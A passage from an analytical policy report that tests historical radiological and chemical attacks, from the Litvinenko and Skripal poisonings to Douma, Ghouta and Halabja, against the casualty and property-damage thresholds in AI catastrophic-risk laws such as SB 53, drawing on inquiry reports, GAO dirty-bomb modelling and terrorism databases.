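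What the attack implies about uplift depends on who sent the letters, though the casualty count and cleanup cost do not. If the Justice Department was right about the sender, the attacker already had the expertise that Aum Shinrikyo lacked and that an AI model might offer a beginner.

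## Radiological attacks, from a Moscow park to Alexander Litvinenko

No known radiological attack has caused mass deaths. The most famous, the 2006 poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London, killed one person. According to American government studies, a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material, could cause billions of dollars in losses while killing few or no people quickly. Some victims might die years later, and nobody could tell which deaths the bomb had caused.

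Radiation harms people in two ways. A very high dose kills cells faster than the body can replace them, which can cause burns, bleeding and death within days or weeks. A lower dose causes no immediate illness but slightly raises the chance of cancer years or decades later. Scientists measure doses in sieverts or millisieverts (mSv), which are thousandths of a sievert. Most people receive roughly 2 to 3 mSv a year from natural sources.

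### A package in a Moscow park and an attack at a hospital

In November 1995 the Chechen rebel leader Shamil Basayev told a Russian television station that a radioactive package was in Moscow's popular Izmailovsky Park. A reporter found it under some leaves. It contained cesium-137, a radioactive material used in medicine and industry, though the CIA thought it probably held only a little, according to Frontline's *Izmailovsky Park*. The Independent reported that the package gave off at least 30 times the normal level of radiation, but that Russian officials did not consider it particularly dangerous to life.

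The package hurt nobody, so it scores zero on all four casualty tests, and it did no significant property damage. It was closer to a threat than an attack, since Basayev himself revealed where it was.

Other attackers have used radioactive material against a particular person. Johnston's *Guangzhou radiological assault, 2002*, an entry in a private database of radiation incidents, describes how a Chinese nuclear scientist, Gu Jiming, exposed a business rival to radiation for about ten weeks at the hospital where the rival worked. The victim suffered memory loss, vomiting and bleeding gums, and some co-workers also had symptoms.

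If any illness counts, the co-workers make the result uncertain, because a hospital can easily have more than 50 people working near one another. But fatigue and headaches are common in any workplace, so a reliable count would need medical evidence of radiation injury for each person. A privately compiled database is good enough to show that the attack happened, but not to decide a close case.

### The murder of Alexander Litvinenko

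Litvinenko was a former officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, who had received asylum in Britain and criticized President Vladimir Putin. On November 1, 2006, he fell ill after meeting two Russians, Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun, at a London hotel. He died on November 23, only a few hours after doctors learned that the cause was polonium-210, a radioactive substance that is dangerous mainly inside the body.

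The Litvinenko Inquiry's *Report into the death of Alexander Litvinenko* (2016), by the retired judge Sir Robert Owen, concluded that Lugovoy and Kovtun had deliberately poisoned him and had tried once before, on October 16. Owen found that they probably acted for the FSB and that Putin probably approved the operation. The Kremlin denies any role. Lugovoy and Kovtun stayed in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens.

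The poisoning left traces of polonium across London. More than 200 police officers worked on the case immediately after Litvinenko's death, and investigators examined over 60 places, including hotels, restaurants, aircraft, hospitals and a football stadium. *Epidemiology of internal contamination with polonium-210 in the London incident, 2006* (2012) identifies 11 London locations with enough contamination to put people's health at risk. Health officials tested more than 700 UK residents connected with those locations and found that 139 had polonium from the poisoning in their bodies, though none had taken in enough to make illness likely.

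That figure took time to emerge. By mid-December 2006, the British health agency had found only eight samples showing exposure, according to a note that ASNR, the French nuclear safety authority, published in translation. Nearly 3,700 people had called a health advice line by then. The early samples accounted for only a minority of the people contaminated, but counting every caller as a casualty would have greatly exaggerated the harm.

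In *Collateral contamination concomitant to the polonium-210 poisoning of Mr Alexander Litvinenko*, Harrison, Smith and colleagues report that 86 people received less than 1 mSv, 43 received between 1 and 10 mSv, and eight received between 10 and 100 mSv, mostly staff at one hotel. They also reassessed medical data on two people treated in Russian hospitals, whose doses were much higher. One had a notably increased risk of cancer, though the estimated doses were too low to cause irreversible organ damage.

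The attack clearly fails the deaths-only test, with one death, and the hospital test, with three known patients. It also fails the severe-injury test, even if both of the patients treated in Russia count. The result of the any-illness test depends on whether contamination counts as an injury. If it does, the total is about 140, above both 50 and 100.

Contamination without illness is better treated as a risk of future injury, which leaves the attack on Litvinenko far below the fifty-person threshold. A lawyer could try to exclude trivial doses by counting only people who received more than 1 mSv, a common legal limit for the public's yearly exposure to artificial radiation. That leaves 51 people (43 + 8) before adding Litvinenko. But the limit is a precaution, not the point at which people become ill, and a single hospital scan can exceed it several times over, so it would be very hard to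 call such a dose a serious injury.

The known costs are also small. *Litwinenkos Vergiftung kostete britischen Steuerzahler Millionen*, from the Belgian broadcaster BRF, puts the cost to British taxpayers at about £3 million, or roughly $6 million at the time. About a third went to the police investigation and the rest to testing people and buildings, so little of it was property damage. Owners and insurers had further costs. Chemistry World's *Decontamination of polonium traces from Litvinenko case presented a mammoth task* reports that the total is unknown and quotes a government decontamination adviser, who said that closing a hotel for a long time costs much more in lost income than cleaning it. Even so, nothing suggests that the total came close to $1 billion.

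### Goiânia as a yardstick

The worst harm from scattered radioactive material in a city came from an accident, not an attack. In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, people unknowingly spread material from abandoned medical equipment through homes and public places, contaminating about 249 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The radiological accident in Goiania* (1988) reports that four people died and 28 suffered radiation burns. Workers demolished seven homes and several other buildings, removed topsoil from large areas and collected 3,500 cubic meters of radioactive waste.

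If none of the four dead were among the 28 people with burns, the severe-injury total is 32, still 19 short of the threshold. According to an IAEA article, only 20 people were hospitalized, including the four who died, so some of the people with burns apparently never stayed in a hospital. Hospital admissions can therefore undercount serious injuries from radiation, whereas they greatly overstated the number of serious injuries after the Tokyo sarin attack.

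| Test | Moscow package, 1995 | Litvinenko, 2006 | Goiânia accident, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths-only | 0, fails | 1, fails | 4, fails |
| Severe-injury | 0, fails | 1 to 3, fails | 28 to 32, fails |
| Hospital | 0, fails | 3, fails | 20, fails |
| Any-illness | 0, fails | Fails, unless contamination counts (about 140) | At least 28, passes if contamination counts (about 249) |
| Property | Fails | Almost certainly fails | Probably fails |

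The property result for Goiânia is less certain because the cleanup was so extensive. But the cleanup would have had to cost about $286,000 per cubic meter of waste to reach $1 billion.

### What studies expect from a dirty bomb

No attacker has successfully used a dirty bomb, so estimates of its effects come from models. *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes two studies in which Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research center, modeled a large device and a considerably smaller one in New York City.

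| Estimated effect | Large device | Smaller device |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths from radiation | 0 | 0 |
| People evacuated | About 195,000 | About 102,000 |
| Deaths caused by the evacuation | About 1,500 | About 800 |
| People relocated | About 14,000 | About 12,000 |
| Lost economic output | About $30 billion | About $24 billion |

In *Economic Impacts of a Radiological Dispersal Device*, a presentation on Sandia's work, Vargas and Trost (2020) expected the device's explosion alone to cause some deaths and serious injuries. Those casualties would count under the AI laws, which do not require that radiation cause the harm, although an ordinary bomb could cause them too.

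The estimates are less firm than they look in the table, because Sandia did not calculate an uncertainty range for either device and partly scaled the smaller device's results from the earlier study. The finding of no early radiation deaths has wider support. Eighteen specialists convened by GAO and the National Academies in 2018 generally agreed that such deaths were unlikely. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) reports the same view from the Department of Homeland Security.

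Federal agencies disagree about which harms the security rules for radioactive materials should consider. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses these materials, bases its rules on early deaths and severe radiation injuries, although its own guidance calls dirty bombs "weapons of mass disruption". GAO urged it to consider evacuation deaths and economic damage as well, but the commission replied that the evidence was too weak to justify the change. One of GAO's experts pointed out that the commission's criteria would hardly justify even its existing rules, because the materials those rules protect are also unlikely to cause early deaths.

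That dispute resembles the choice between tests for the AI laws. A dirty bomb would count much the same as an ordinary explosion under a deaths-only test applied soon after an attack, no matter how much of a city people had to leave.

### Why the property test would do most of the work

The $30 billion and $24 billion can't be compared directly with the laws' $1 billion, which covers property damage. Sandia estimated losses in gross domestic product, the value of everything the economy produces, over about ten years. Those losses can include the output of an undamaged shop that closes because customers are afraid. Government spending on workers to replace contaminated walls, however, adds to output, so it can partly cancel out the cost of that damage in the total.

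Vargas and Trost identify "perception and avoidance" as the largest economic impact, ahead of decontamination. If fear keeps tourists away from New York, the money they would have spent there is no more likely to count as property damage than the mail revenue lost after the anthrax letters.

The physical damage alone would probably still exceed $1 billion. According to GAO, a 2019 hospital accident with a small amount of radioactive material led to $150 million in cleanup and other costs for one building. Seven buildings with similar costs would exceed $1 billion. Vargas and Trost list 258 buildings in need of major decontamination after the modeled New York attack, so an average of about $3.9 million each would be enough. Some of that work would include replacing the outside of buildings, which is easier to call property damage than wiping down a room.

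Lost homes alone could also be enough. If the 14,000 relocated people lost an average of about $71,000 in property, the total would reach $1 billion. Temporary relocation is a weaker case, as with the buildings closed after the anthrax letters.

The cost also depends on the cleanup standard. One of GAO's experts said that local people will always want a cleaner result than federal guidance recommends, partly to protect trade and the area's reputation. Two cities with the same contamination could therefore have very different bills, and a developer assessing the risk would have to guess how clean each city's residents would want it to be. The expert also thought New York might be a best case because it is unusually well prepared.

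Few businesses have insurance that covers a radiological attack, so the federal government might pay for much of the damage. That would not affect the property test, which is based on the amount of damage regardless of who pays for it.

### Deaths from the evacuation

If deaths from evacuation counted, Sandia's estimates of them would easily pass the deaths-only test. Sandia based these estimates on the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan, where, one of GAO's experts noted, radiation killed few people but the evacuation killed many. Moving frail people away from their homes and regular care can kill them even if they receive no significant dose of radiation.

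For the large device, Sandia's estimate of 1,500 deaths among 195,000 evacuees is a death rate of about 0.77 percent. At that rate, evacuating about 6,600 people would lead to 51 deaths. The rate may not apply to New York, because the Fukushima evacuation followed an earthquake and tsunami that had already disrupted transport and medical care, and the evacuees may have been older or sicker than people in the modeled area. But even if Sandia overestimated the rate tenfold, the large device would still cause about 150 evacuation deaths.

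It is harder to say whether the attack would have legally caused the evacuation deaths. Officials would order the evacuation, and they might order too many people to leave. A developer could argue that this decision caused the deaths. But evacuation is a predictable response to a dirty bomb, and the AI laws concern foreseeable risks. A court would probably count at least the deaths from a reasonable evacuation.

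Some of these victims would be identifiable, such as a patient who died while being moved from a hospital. Others would be elderly people who died months later from a heart condition or pneumonia, and their doctors could not be sure they would otherwise have lived. A rise in the death rate could show the total even if the cause of many individual deaths remained unclear.

### Cancers that nobody could trace

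Delayed illness complicates casualty counts even when there is only one victim. Johnston's *Zheleznodorozhny criminal radiological act, 1995* describes a truck driver near Moscow whom someone exposed to radiation for five months. When he sought treatment, he had lost hair and had low blood counts. After eight months of treatment, he developed a serious bone marrow disease. Doctors could connect the disease with the exposure because his dose was so high, but a casualty count from the first week would have missed it.

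With low doses, there may never be an identifiable victim, so deaths are usually estimated by multiplying the number of people exposed by their average dose and by the risk of fatal cancer per unit of dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose models Harrison and colleagues used, puts that risk at about 5 percent per sievert.

In London the result is tiny. Even if everyone whom Harrison and colleagues placed in each dose range had received the maximum for that range, the combined dose would be 1.3 sieverts:

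(86 × 1) + (43 × 10) + (8 × 100) = 1,316 mSv

At 5 percent per sievert, that gives about 0.07 expected cancer deaths among 137 people. This estimate leaves out the two people treated in Russia and anyone officials never tested. The Moscow Times reported that a lawyer for the London police told the inquiry the long-term effects on Londoners would never be known. That is true of individual cases, but the measured doses make a large number of deaths very unlikely.

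A small dose to many more people gives a different answer. Federal guidance recommends relocating people who would receive 20 mSv in the first year after a radiological emergency. Suppose that 102,000 people, as many as Sandia expected to evacuate after the smaller attack, each received half that dose. Sandia did not predict this dose, but people could receive it without reaching the level for relocation. The expected number of cancer deaths would be:

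102,000 × 0.01 sievert × 0.05 per sievert = 51

That is just enough to cross the fifty-person threshold. Nonfatal cancers would add to the total, since most would count as serious injuries. But there might have been no illnesses in the first year.

No one could identify the 51 people later, either. About one in five Americans dies of cancer, so roughly 20,400 of the 102,000 would die of it anyway. The attack would raise that number by 0.25 percent. Chance alone would typically move it up or down by about 130, so even a complete record of deaths might not reveal the increase. The probability that the attack caused any given cancer death in the group would be about one in 400. A court that required proof that the attack more likely than not caused each death would therefore count none of them.

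The calculation also assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, however small the dose. Regulators use this assumption because it is cautious and fits the evidence at higher doses, but researchers cannot directly confirm it at very low ones. The commission warns against predicting cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses across large populations. A dose of 10 mSv is larger than that, but still low enough that the true number of deaths could be well below 51, or above it.

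These difficulties matter less for a developer's assessment than for a count after an attack, because a developer can estimate how many victims there might be without identifying them. If the expected number of deaths were 51, and the estimate were correct, the chance of more than 50 would be slightly better than even. Because the AI laws set no cutoff date for counting victims, the same attack could pose a catastrophic risk in advance and leave no more than 50 identifiable victims afterward.

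## Chemical attacks on both sides of fifty deaths

Deaths from a chemical attack are easier to count than cancers from a dirty bomb, because most of the deaths occur within hours or days. Governments carried out the best-known chemical attacks that killed more than fifty people. Iraqi forces killed thousands at Halabja in 1988, and Syrian forces killed hundreds in Ghouta in 2013 and at least 74 people in Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

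Two other attacks killed slightly fewer than fifty people. Poisoned food killed about 42 people near Nanjing, China, in 2002, and a chlorine attack killed 43 in Douma, Syria, in 2018. Both probably still cross the fifty-person threshold, because it also counts serious injuries and fewer than ten seriously injured survivors would be enough.

### One death in Salisbury and Amesbury

In March 2018 two Russian military intelligence officers tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former colleague convicted of treason in Russia, at his home in Salisbury, England. They used Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed and were unconscious for long periods, but survived. Almost four months later, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess came into contact with Novichok from a fake perfume bottle that her partner, Charlie Rowley, had found and given her.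 She died on July 8.

A public inquiry led by Lord Hughes, a senior British judge, linked the two poisonings. In *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess*, Hughes (2025) concluded that the officers had abandoned the bottle after the attack on Skripal and that President Putin must have authorized the operation. Russia denies involvement.

Five people died or were clearly in serious condition: Sturgess, the two Skripals, Rowley and Nick Bailey, a police officer who spent about 16 days in intensive care. Hughes also describes milder effects on two other police officers and on a woman and her daughter. The total of nine people is far too low to meet any of the casualty tests.

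Newswav's *Vladimir Putin ordered Skripal novichok poisonings in show of ‘Russian power’* gives a larger figure, reporting that the inquiry heard of 87 people "admitted to A&E" (the emergency department). If all 87 had been inpatients, the poisonings would pass the hospital test. But people can go to an emergency department because they are worried and leave the same day, and the inquiry's report describes only a handful of injuries, so the 87 are better treated as people who sought help.

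Many more people were in danger than were hurt. Hughes writes that even a small quantity of Novichok could kill "many thousands" and that the officers showed no regard for the risk of "death of, or serious injury to, an uncountable number of innocent people". The wording is very close to that of the AI laws, but it describes a hazard, and the number of people a poison could kill in theory is a poor guide to how many it will probably reach.

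Hughes also found it "entirely foreseeable" that the attack might kill or injure people other than Skripal. A developer assessing a similar risk under the AI laws would have to ask more narrowly whether it was foreseeable that more than 50 people would die or be seriously injured. The risk from the bottle could have met that test in advance, even though the bottle killed one person.

The poisonings also show that a death toll can depend on when it is counted. The attack on Skripal had killed nobody by the end of June 2018. Counting Salisbury and Amesbury as one incident adds a death four months after the attack, although the combined total is still only five dead or seriously injured.

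### Chlorine bombs in Iraq

Between October 2006 and the middle of 2007, insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to more than a dozen vehicle bombs. The explosions caused most of the deaths, and the gas made many more people ill. On March 16, 2007, three bombs in Anbar province killed two police officers and sickened about 350 people, according to the US military. About 100 fell ill at one site and 250 at another, so each of those two bombs would meet the any-illness test on its own.

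The deadliest attack that news reports linked to chlorine struck a market in Diyala province in May 2007. It reportedly killed 32 people and injured about 50. No single bomb in the campaign is known to have killed more than fifty people. The bombings together did kill more than fifty, but they took place over several months in different towns, so they are hard to call a single incident.

The Diyala attack reportedly killed 32 people and injured 50. Whether it crosses the threshold depends more on what hurt the victims than on how many there were. If every death counts, only 19 of the injured, or 38 percent, would need to have serious injuries for the attack to cross it. If only harm from chlorine counts, the total could be close to zero.

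### Whether blast deaths count

The wording of the AI laws favors counting blast deaths from a chemical bomb, because someone killed by flying metal in the attack died in that incident. Deaths need not come from the poison, or from radiation in the case of a dirty bomb.

The requirement that the model "materially contribute" to the harm, however, could exclude some attacks with more than fifty casualties. Suppose a group already has a bomb that would kill 45 people, and a model helps only with adding a chemical that seriously injures another ten. The incident has 55 casualties, but the model's help affected only ten of them, so its developer could reasonably argue that the model did not contribute to the 45 deaths.

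One way to settle the matter is to compare the attack with what the same bomb would have done without the chemical. This would exclude deaths that the model's help did not affect. It would include people whom the blast injured and the gas then killed, and any blast deaths that happened only because the model had helped the attackers carry out the whole attack. This comparison fits the idea of a contribution better than simply dividing the victims by cause of death.

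Counting only the deaths caused by the chemical would be difficult. If 40 people died of blast injuries, five died of poisoning and ten died with both kinds of injury, the incident would have 55 deaths, but the chemical could have caused anywhere from five to 15 of them. Doctors would need to examine each of the ten, and they might still disagree. In a war, many families bury the dead before anyone can do an autopsy.

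Fires raise the opposite problem. In 1990 an arsonist killed 87 people at the Happy Land social club in New York, most of whom died from smoke rather than burns. Smoke contains toxic gases, but few people would call the fire a chemical attack. Whether an attack involved a chemical weapon therefore depends on what the attacker used and for what purpose, as well as on the medical cause of death.

### Forty-two deaths near Nanjing

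In September 2002 hundreds of people fell ill after eating breakfast snacks from a shop in Tangshan, a township of Nanjing. Chen Zhengping, who owned a competing shop, confessed that he had poisoned the food because he was jealous of his rival's success. A court sentenced him to death within weeks.

Reports of the sentencing give different death tolls. The Irish Times' *Death sentence as 42 die after rival's food is poisoned* gives 42 deaths and more than 300 people affected, citing the website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. CBS News' *Man Sentenced In China Poison Case* gives 38 deaths, citing a court official, and up to 300 people sickened. The Irish Times' *China executes man over 42 food deaths* also gives the higher figure, and reports that a higher court upheld the sentence and called the evidence "reliable and ample".

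Both figures are below 51, and 42 is probably the better one, since Chinese state media still used it after the appeal. The difference of four deaths may reflect patients who died later, or officials and journalists working from different lists.

One much higher estimate would put the attack above fifty deaths. According to ChinaFile (2005), the authorities banned news of the poisoning until reports from abroad forced them to lift the ban 36 hours later, by which time about 100 people had died. It gives no source for that number. The ban is a good reason to distrust the official count, but censorship also encourages rumors, and foreign news reports two weeks later still gave 38 or 42 deaths. The estimate of 100 can't be ruled out, but it is too poorly supported to place the attack above the threshold.

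The severe-injury test is much easier to pass. If 42 people died, nine seriously ill survivors would be enough, or 3 percent of the 300 people affected. If 38 died, 13 would be enough, or a little over 4 percent. VOA's *Chinese Snack Shop Owner Sentenced to Death for Poisoning Deaths* describes about 300 people as "seriously ill", though news reports often use that phrase loosely, and the People's Daily said only that people were affected "to varying extents". Still, a poison that killed about 40 people very probably made at least 13 others seriously ill.

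The main objection to counting the case is that few people would think of the rat poison Chen used as a chemical weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention, like the Biological Weapons Convention, defines weapons mainly by purpose, so a chemical sold for pest control becomes a weapon when someone intends to kill people with it. The AI laws do not adopt that definition, but a court that rejected it would have to explain why a poisoning that killed 42 people was less of a catastrophe because the poison came from a shop.

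### Forty-three deaths in Douma

On April 7, 2018, during a Syrian government offensive to retake Douma, a city near Damascus, chlorine filled a residential building and killed people inside. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2023), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force was responsible. Its investigators identified 43 of the dead by name and reported that the gas affected dozens more. Chlorine also mildly affected the first people to arrive at a second building.

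Syria and Russia denied the attack and suggested that opponents of the government had staged it. The OPCW team examined that claim and found no concrete information to support it. The team had 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples, but Syria refused to let it visit the sites. Its standard of "reasonable grounds" is also lower than the proof a criminal court requires. The count of 43 deaths is still more precise than the counts for most wartime attacks because it is based on a list of names.

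The attack killed 43 people, eight short of the 51 needed to meet the deaths-only test. It probably meets the severe-injury test, which would require only eight badly hurt survivors. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, reports that an earlier OPCW mission put the number of injured between 70 and 500. Eight people would be 11 percent of the lower figure and less than 2 percent of the higher one. Many of the injured may have had only mild symptoms, but gas concentrated enough to kill 43 people in one building probably caused serious harm to at least eight others.

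It is less certain whether the attack would meet the threshold of 100 in earlier bills. It would need 57 serious injuries, which is 81 percent of the injured on the low estimate and 11 percent on the high one, so the available figures do not allow a confident answer.

All 43 deaths took place in the same building, so the result is the same whether or not the two buildings count as one incident. Ordinary bombing also killed people in Douma during the offensive, but the investigators attributed these 43 deaths to the gas, so the result does not depend on how a court would treat blast deaths.

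### Three state attacks above fifty deaths

Syrian aircraft attacked Khan Shaykhun, a town in northwestern Syria, with sarin on the morning of April 4, 2017. *Acute Health Effects and Outcome Following Sarin Gas Attacks in Khan Shaykhun* (Alsaleh, Elsafti Elsaeidy and colleagues, 2022) gives at least 74 dead and more than 557 injured, citing the opposition's health authority. Some later counts are around 90 dead, and the Union of Medical Care and Relief Organizations, an aid group, reported 100 or more. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, but the government denied it.

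All these counts are above 50, so the attack passes the deaths-only test at the current figure. At the older figure of 100, the result depends on which count is right. If 74 people died, it would take 26 serious injuries to bring the total to 100, or about 5 percent of the 557 people injured. Alsaleh and colleagues studied the records of 17 patients at the nearest hospital and found that two of them, or 12 percent, needed a ventilator. If that rate applied to all the injured, about 66 people would have needed one, bringing the total of deaths and serious injuries to 140.

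The 17 patients may not have been typical. They were fewer than 3 percent of the victims, and the hospital had only three doctors, who put treatment ahead of record-keeping. Still, a rate less than half the study's would be enough for the attack to reach 100. All 17 patients survived, and 13 went home within a day, which also supports the view that hospital admission is a poor measure of lasting injury.

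On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying sarin struck opposition-held suburbs of Damascus in the Ghouta area. United Nations inspectors confirmed the use of sarin but had no mandate to say who was responsible. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government, which blamed its opponents.

| Source of the estimate | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| French intelligence | At least 281 | Victims visible in videos |
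| British intelligence | At least 350 | A minimum figure |
| Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity | 355 | Patients who died in three hospitals it supported |
| Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group | 502 | The group's own documentation |
| US government | 1,429 | A preliminary total |

The highest estimate is about five times the lowest, mainly because several of the sources counted only the deaths they could document. A count of bodies in videos misses anyone who wasn't filmed, and a hospital count misses people who died at home. The US figure may be closer to the full toll, but the government did not publish enough detail for others to check it.

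The uncertainty of more than a thousand deaths at Ghouta does not affect whether the attack meets the fifty-person threshold, because even 281 deaths is more than five times the number required. The rockets hit two separate areas, but treating them as separate incidents would not change the result, because at least one area must have had 141 or more deaths. For Nanjing, an uncertainty of ten deaths would matter to whether the attack meets the threshold.

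Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons on March 16, 1988, near the end of the Iran–Iraq War. Researchers later collected the names of about 3,200 of the dead, and the most widely used estimate is 5,000 deaths. Thousands more were injured, and some survivors still had lung and eye disease decades later. In 2010, an Iraqi court sentenced Ali Hassan al-Majid, who had directed the campaign against the Kurds, to death for the attack.

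Iraqi forces also bombed Halabja with ordinary explosives, so chemicals may not have caused all the deaths. But the attack would pass the deaths-only test even if chemicals had caused only 2 percent of the 3,200 documented deaths, or 64.

The AI laws' definition of catastrophic risk does not require the attacker to be a private group, so an attack by a foreign army could count. It is harder to say whether a model could have contributed materially. Syria and Iraq already had chemical weapons programs with their own specialists, and advice that would be expert-level for a beginner might have made no difference to them. The state attacks show how many people chemical weapons can kill, but they are weak evidence about what a small group could do with a model's help.

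### The Moscow theater siege

In October 2002 about 40 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theater and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. After three days Russian security forces released an anesthetic gas into the building and stormed it. They killed the militants, but about 130 hostages died, nearly all from the effects of the gas. A victims' organization puts the hostage death toll above 170.

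Every death count for the siege meets the deaths-only test, yet many lists of chemical attacks leave it out. The militants had guns and explosives, so a list of terrorist attacks would normally classify it as a hostage-taking. The authorities released the gas to try to save the hostages. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that the decision to use gas did not violate the right to life, but the poor planning of the rescue did.

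Whether the gas was a chemical weapon is also debatable. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals that temporarily incapacitate people as well as those that kill, but it allows some uses of toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2021, 19 years after the siege, the treaty's members decided that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system was not consistent with that exception. Their decision would not settle how a California court should classify the gas.

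SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. If the FBI used gas in a rescue like the one in the Moscow siege and a court found its conduct lawful, the deaths would fall outside the definition. The exclusion does not mention state police or foreign governments, so the same operation by either of them could count. On the plain wording, the Moscow siege itself could therefore count, provided that the gas was a weapon.

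### Jonestown

Jim Jones, the leader of an American religious movement called the Peoples Temple, had moved about a thousand followers to a settlement in Guyana. On November 18, 1978, gunmen from the group killed Congressman Leo Ryan and four other people at a nearby airstrip. Jones then told his followers to die. More than 900 people died at the settlement, almost all from cyanide poisoning.

Jonestown was at least partly a mass murder, but lists of chemical attacks usually omit it because people remember it as a mass suicide. About 300 of the dead were children, who could not have consented, and their deaths alone are about six times the fifty-death threshold. Armed guards surrounded the adults, and nobody knows how many adults died willingly.

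Jonestown is also omitted because the victims belonged to the same group as their killers, whereas terrorism researchers usually look for violence meant to frighten or coerce a wider public. The AI laws have no such requirement, and poisoning a child who has not agreed to die is hard to distinguish from any other use of a chemical to kill.

### Whether anyone without a state has killed more than fifty

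There is no well-documented case of a private group or individual killing more than fifty outsiders in a single chemical attack. The claim is harder to defend without the limit to outsiders, because Jonestown contradicts it unless killings within a group do not count as attacks.

The known attempts support the narrower claim. Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people in Tokyo. In 1946 a group of Jewish avengers poisoned bread meant for German prisoners near Nuremberg and made about 2,000 people ill, but no deaths have been confirmed. The Islamic State used chemical weapons repeatedly in Iraq and Syria and injured hundreds of people, but none of its attacks is confirmed to have killed more than fifty.

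Other cases are harder to classify. Adulterated alcohol has killed more than fifty people on several occasions, but the sellers wanted to make money and did not intend to kill their customers. In Uganda in 2000, police found hundreds of bodies in mass graves linked to a religious sect and suspected its leaders of poisoning or strangling many of the victims. The victims were again members of the group, and they did not all die at once.

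The Nanjing case is the most serious challenge to the narrower claim. If about 100 people died, one man acting alone killed more than fifty outsiders. Even on the official figure, he came within nine deaths of doing so, without Aum's large organization, money or trained scientists. The absence of a confirmed case above fifty is therefore poor evidence that people without a state's backing cannot carry out such an attack.

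## The cases side by side and the wider record

Private groups or individuals carried out the first nine of the sixteen cases below, and the evidence points to governments in the other seven. If a case has one result, it applies at both the current threshold of more than 50 people and the older one of 100. If it has two, the result at 50 comes first. "Depends" means the result could change with disputed figures or with how a court would read the law. The other results are the most likely ones.

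| Case | Deaths-only | Severe-injury | Hospital | Any-illness | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonestown, 1978 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Rajneeshee poisoning, 1984 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Aum's biological attacks, 1990–1995 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Matsumoto sarin attack, 1994 | Fail | Fail | Pass / fail | Pass | Fail |
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | Fail | Pass / fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
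| Moscow park package, 1995 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Depends |
| Nanjing poisoning, 2002 | Fail | Pass / depends | Pass / depends | Pass | Fail |
| Diyala chlorine bomb, 2007 | Fail | Depends / fail | Depends / fail | Depends / fail | Fail |
| Halabja, 1988 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | No estimate |
| Moscow theater siege, 2002 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
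| Litvinenko poisoning, 2006 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Depends | Fail |
| Ghouta, 2013 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | No estimate |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Pass / depends | Pass | Pass | Pass | No estimate |
| Douma, 2018 | Fail | Pass / depends | Pass / depends | Pass | No estimate |
| Salisbury and Amesbury, 2018 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Jonestown is the only non-state case that meets the threshold on deaths alone, and almost all the dead there belonged to the group that killed them. If serious injuries count too, Tokyo and Nanjing also qualify, and perhaps Diyala. The anthrax letters may qualify on property damage, and they are the only case in which the result of that test is in real doubt. The Rajneeshee poisoning qualifies only if a court treats fairly ordinary food poisoning as a serious injury.

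If the threshold were 100 deaths and severe injuries combined, Tokyo would again fall short and Nanjing would be uncertain. No non-state attack on outsiders would then clearly meet it.

### What the databases count

People remember these cases because they were serious or strange, so they are not a fair sample of chemical, biological and radiological attacks. Binder and Ackerman (2019), in *Pick Your POICN*, blame the shortage of systematic research on the lack of a comprehensive database. START now maintains two large databases.

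The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) covers terrorism of every kind since 1970. The other database covers only CBRN events by non-state groups and individuals since 1990, and includes plots that never became attacks. An earlier version, START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, had 517 events. Binder (2025) reports in *Foundational Datasets* that its successor had 593 by 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. START has also begun a smaller database of purely criminal cases.

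The GTD figures below come from Tin, Granholm and colleagues (2021), in *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, and the others from Binder.

| Record | Attacks | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTD, chemical, 1970–2018 | 347 | 921 | 13,361 |
| GTD, biological, 1970–2018 | 31 | 9 | 806 |
| GTD, radiological, 1970–2018 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| START's non-state CBRN database, 1990–2024 | 284 | At least 546 | At least 5,845 |
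| START's criminal database, mainly 2014–2023 | 48 | At least 64 | At least 3,180 |

The 390 attacks make up less than 0.3 percent of all terrorist attacks in the GTD. Biological attacks alone make up about 0.02 percent, though their number depends on the rules for including doubtful cases. *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) counts 33 between 1970 and 2019, while *Going Viral*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, counts 38 for the same years in the same database.

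Most attacks killed nobody. Binder finds known deaths from the weapon's chemical, biological or radioactive material in 65 of the 284 attacks, or 23 percent (the report gives 31.3 percent, apparently by mistake). The death toll is unknown for another 28. Even if all 28 were fatal, two-thirds would have killed no one, so the median death toll is zero.

Injuries are more common. At least 159 of the attacks, or 56 percent, injured someone, so the median number of injuries is at least one, and at most 44 percent of the attacks caused no casualties. Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, find that for every type of chemical in the GTD, the most common numbers of deaths and injuries are both zero.

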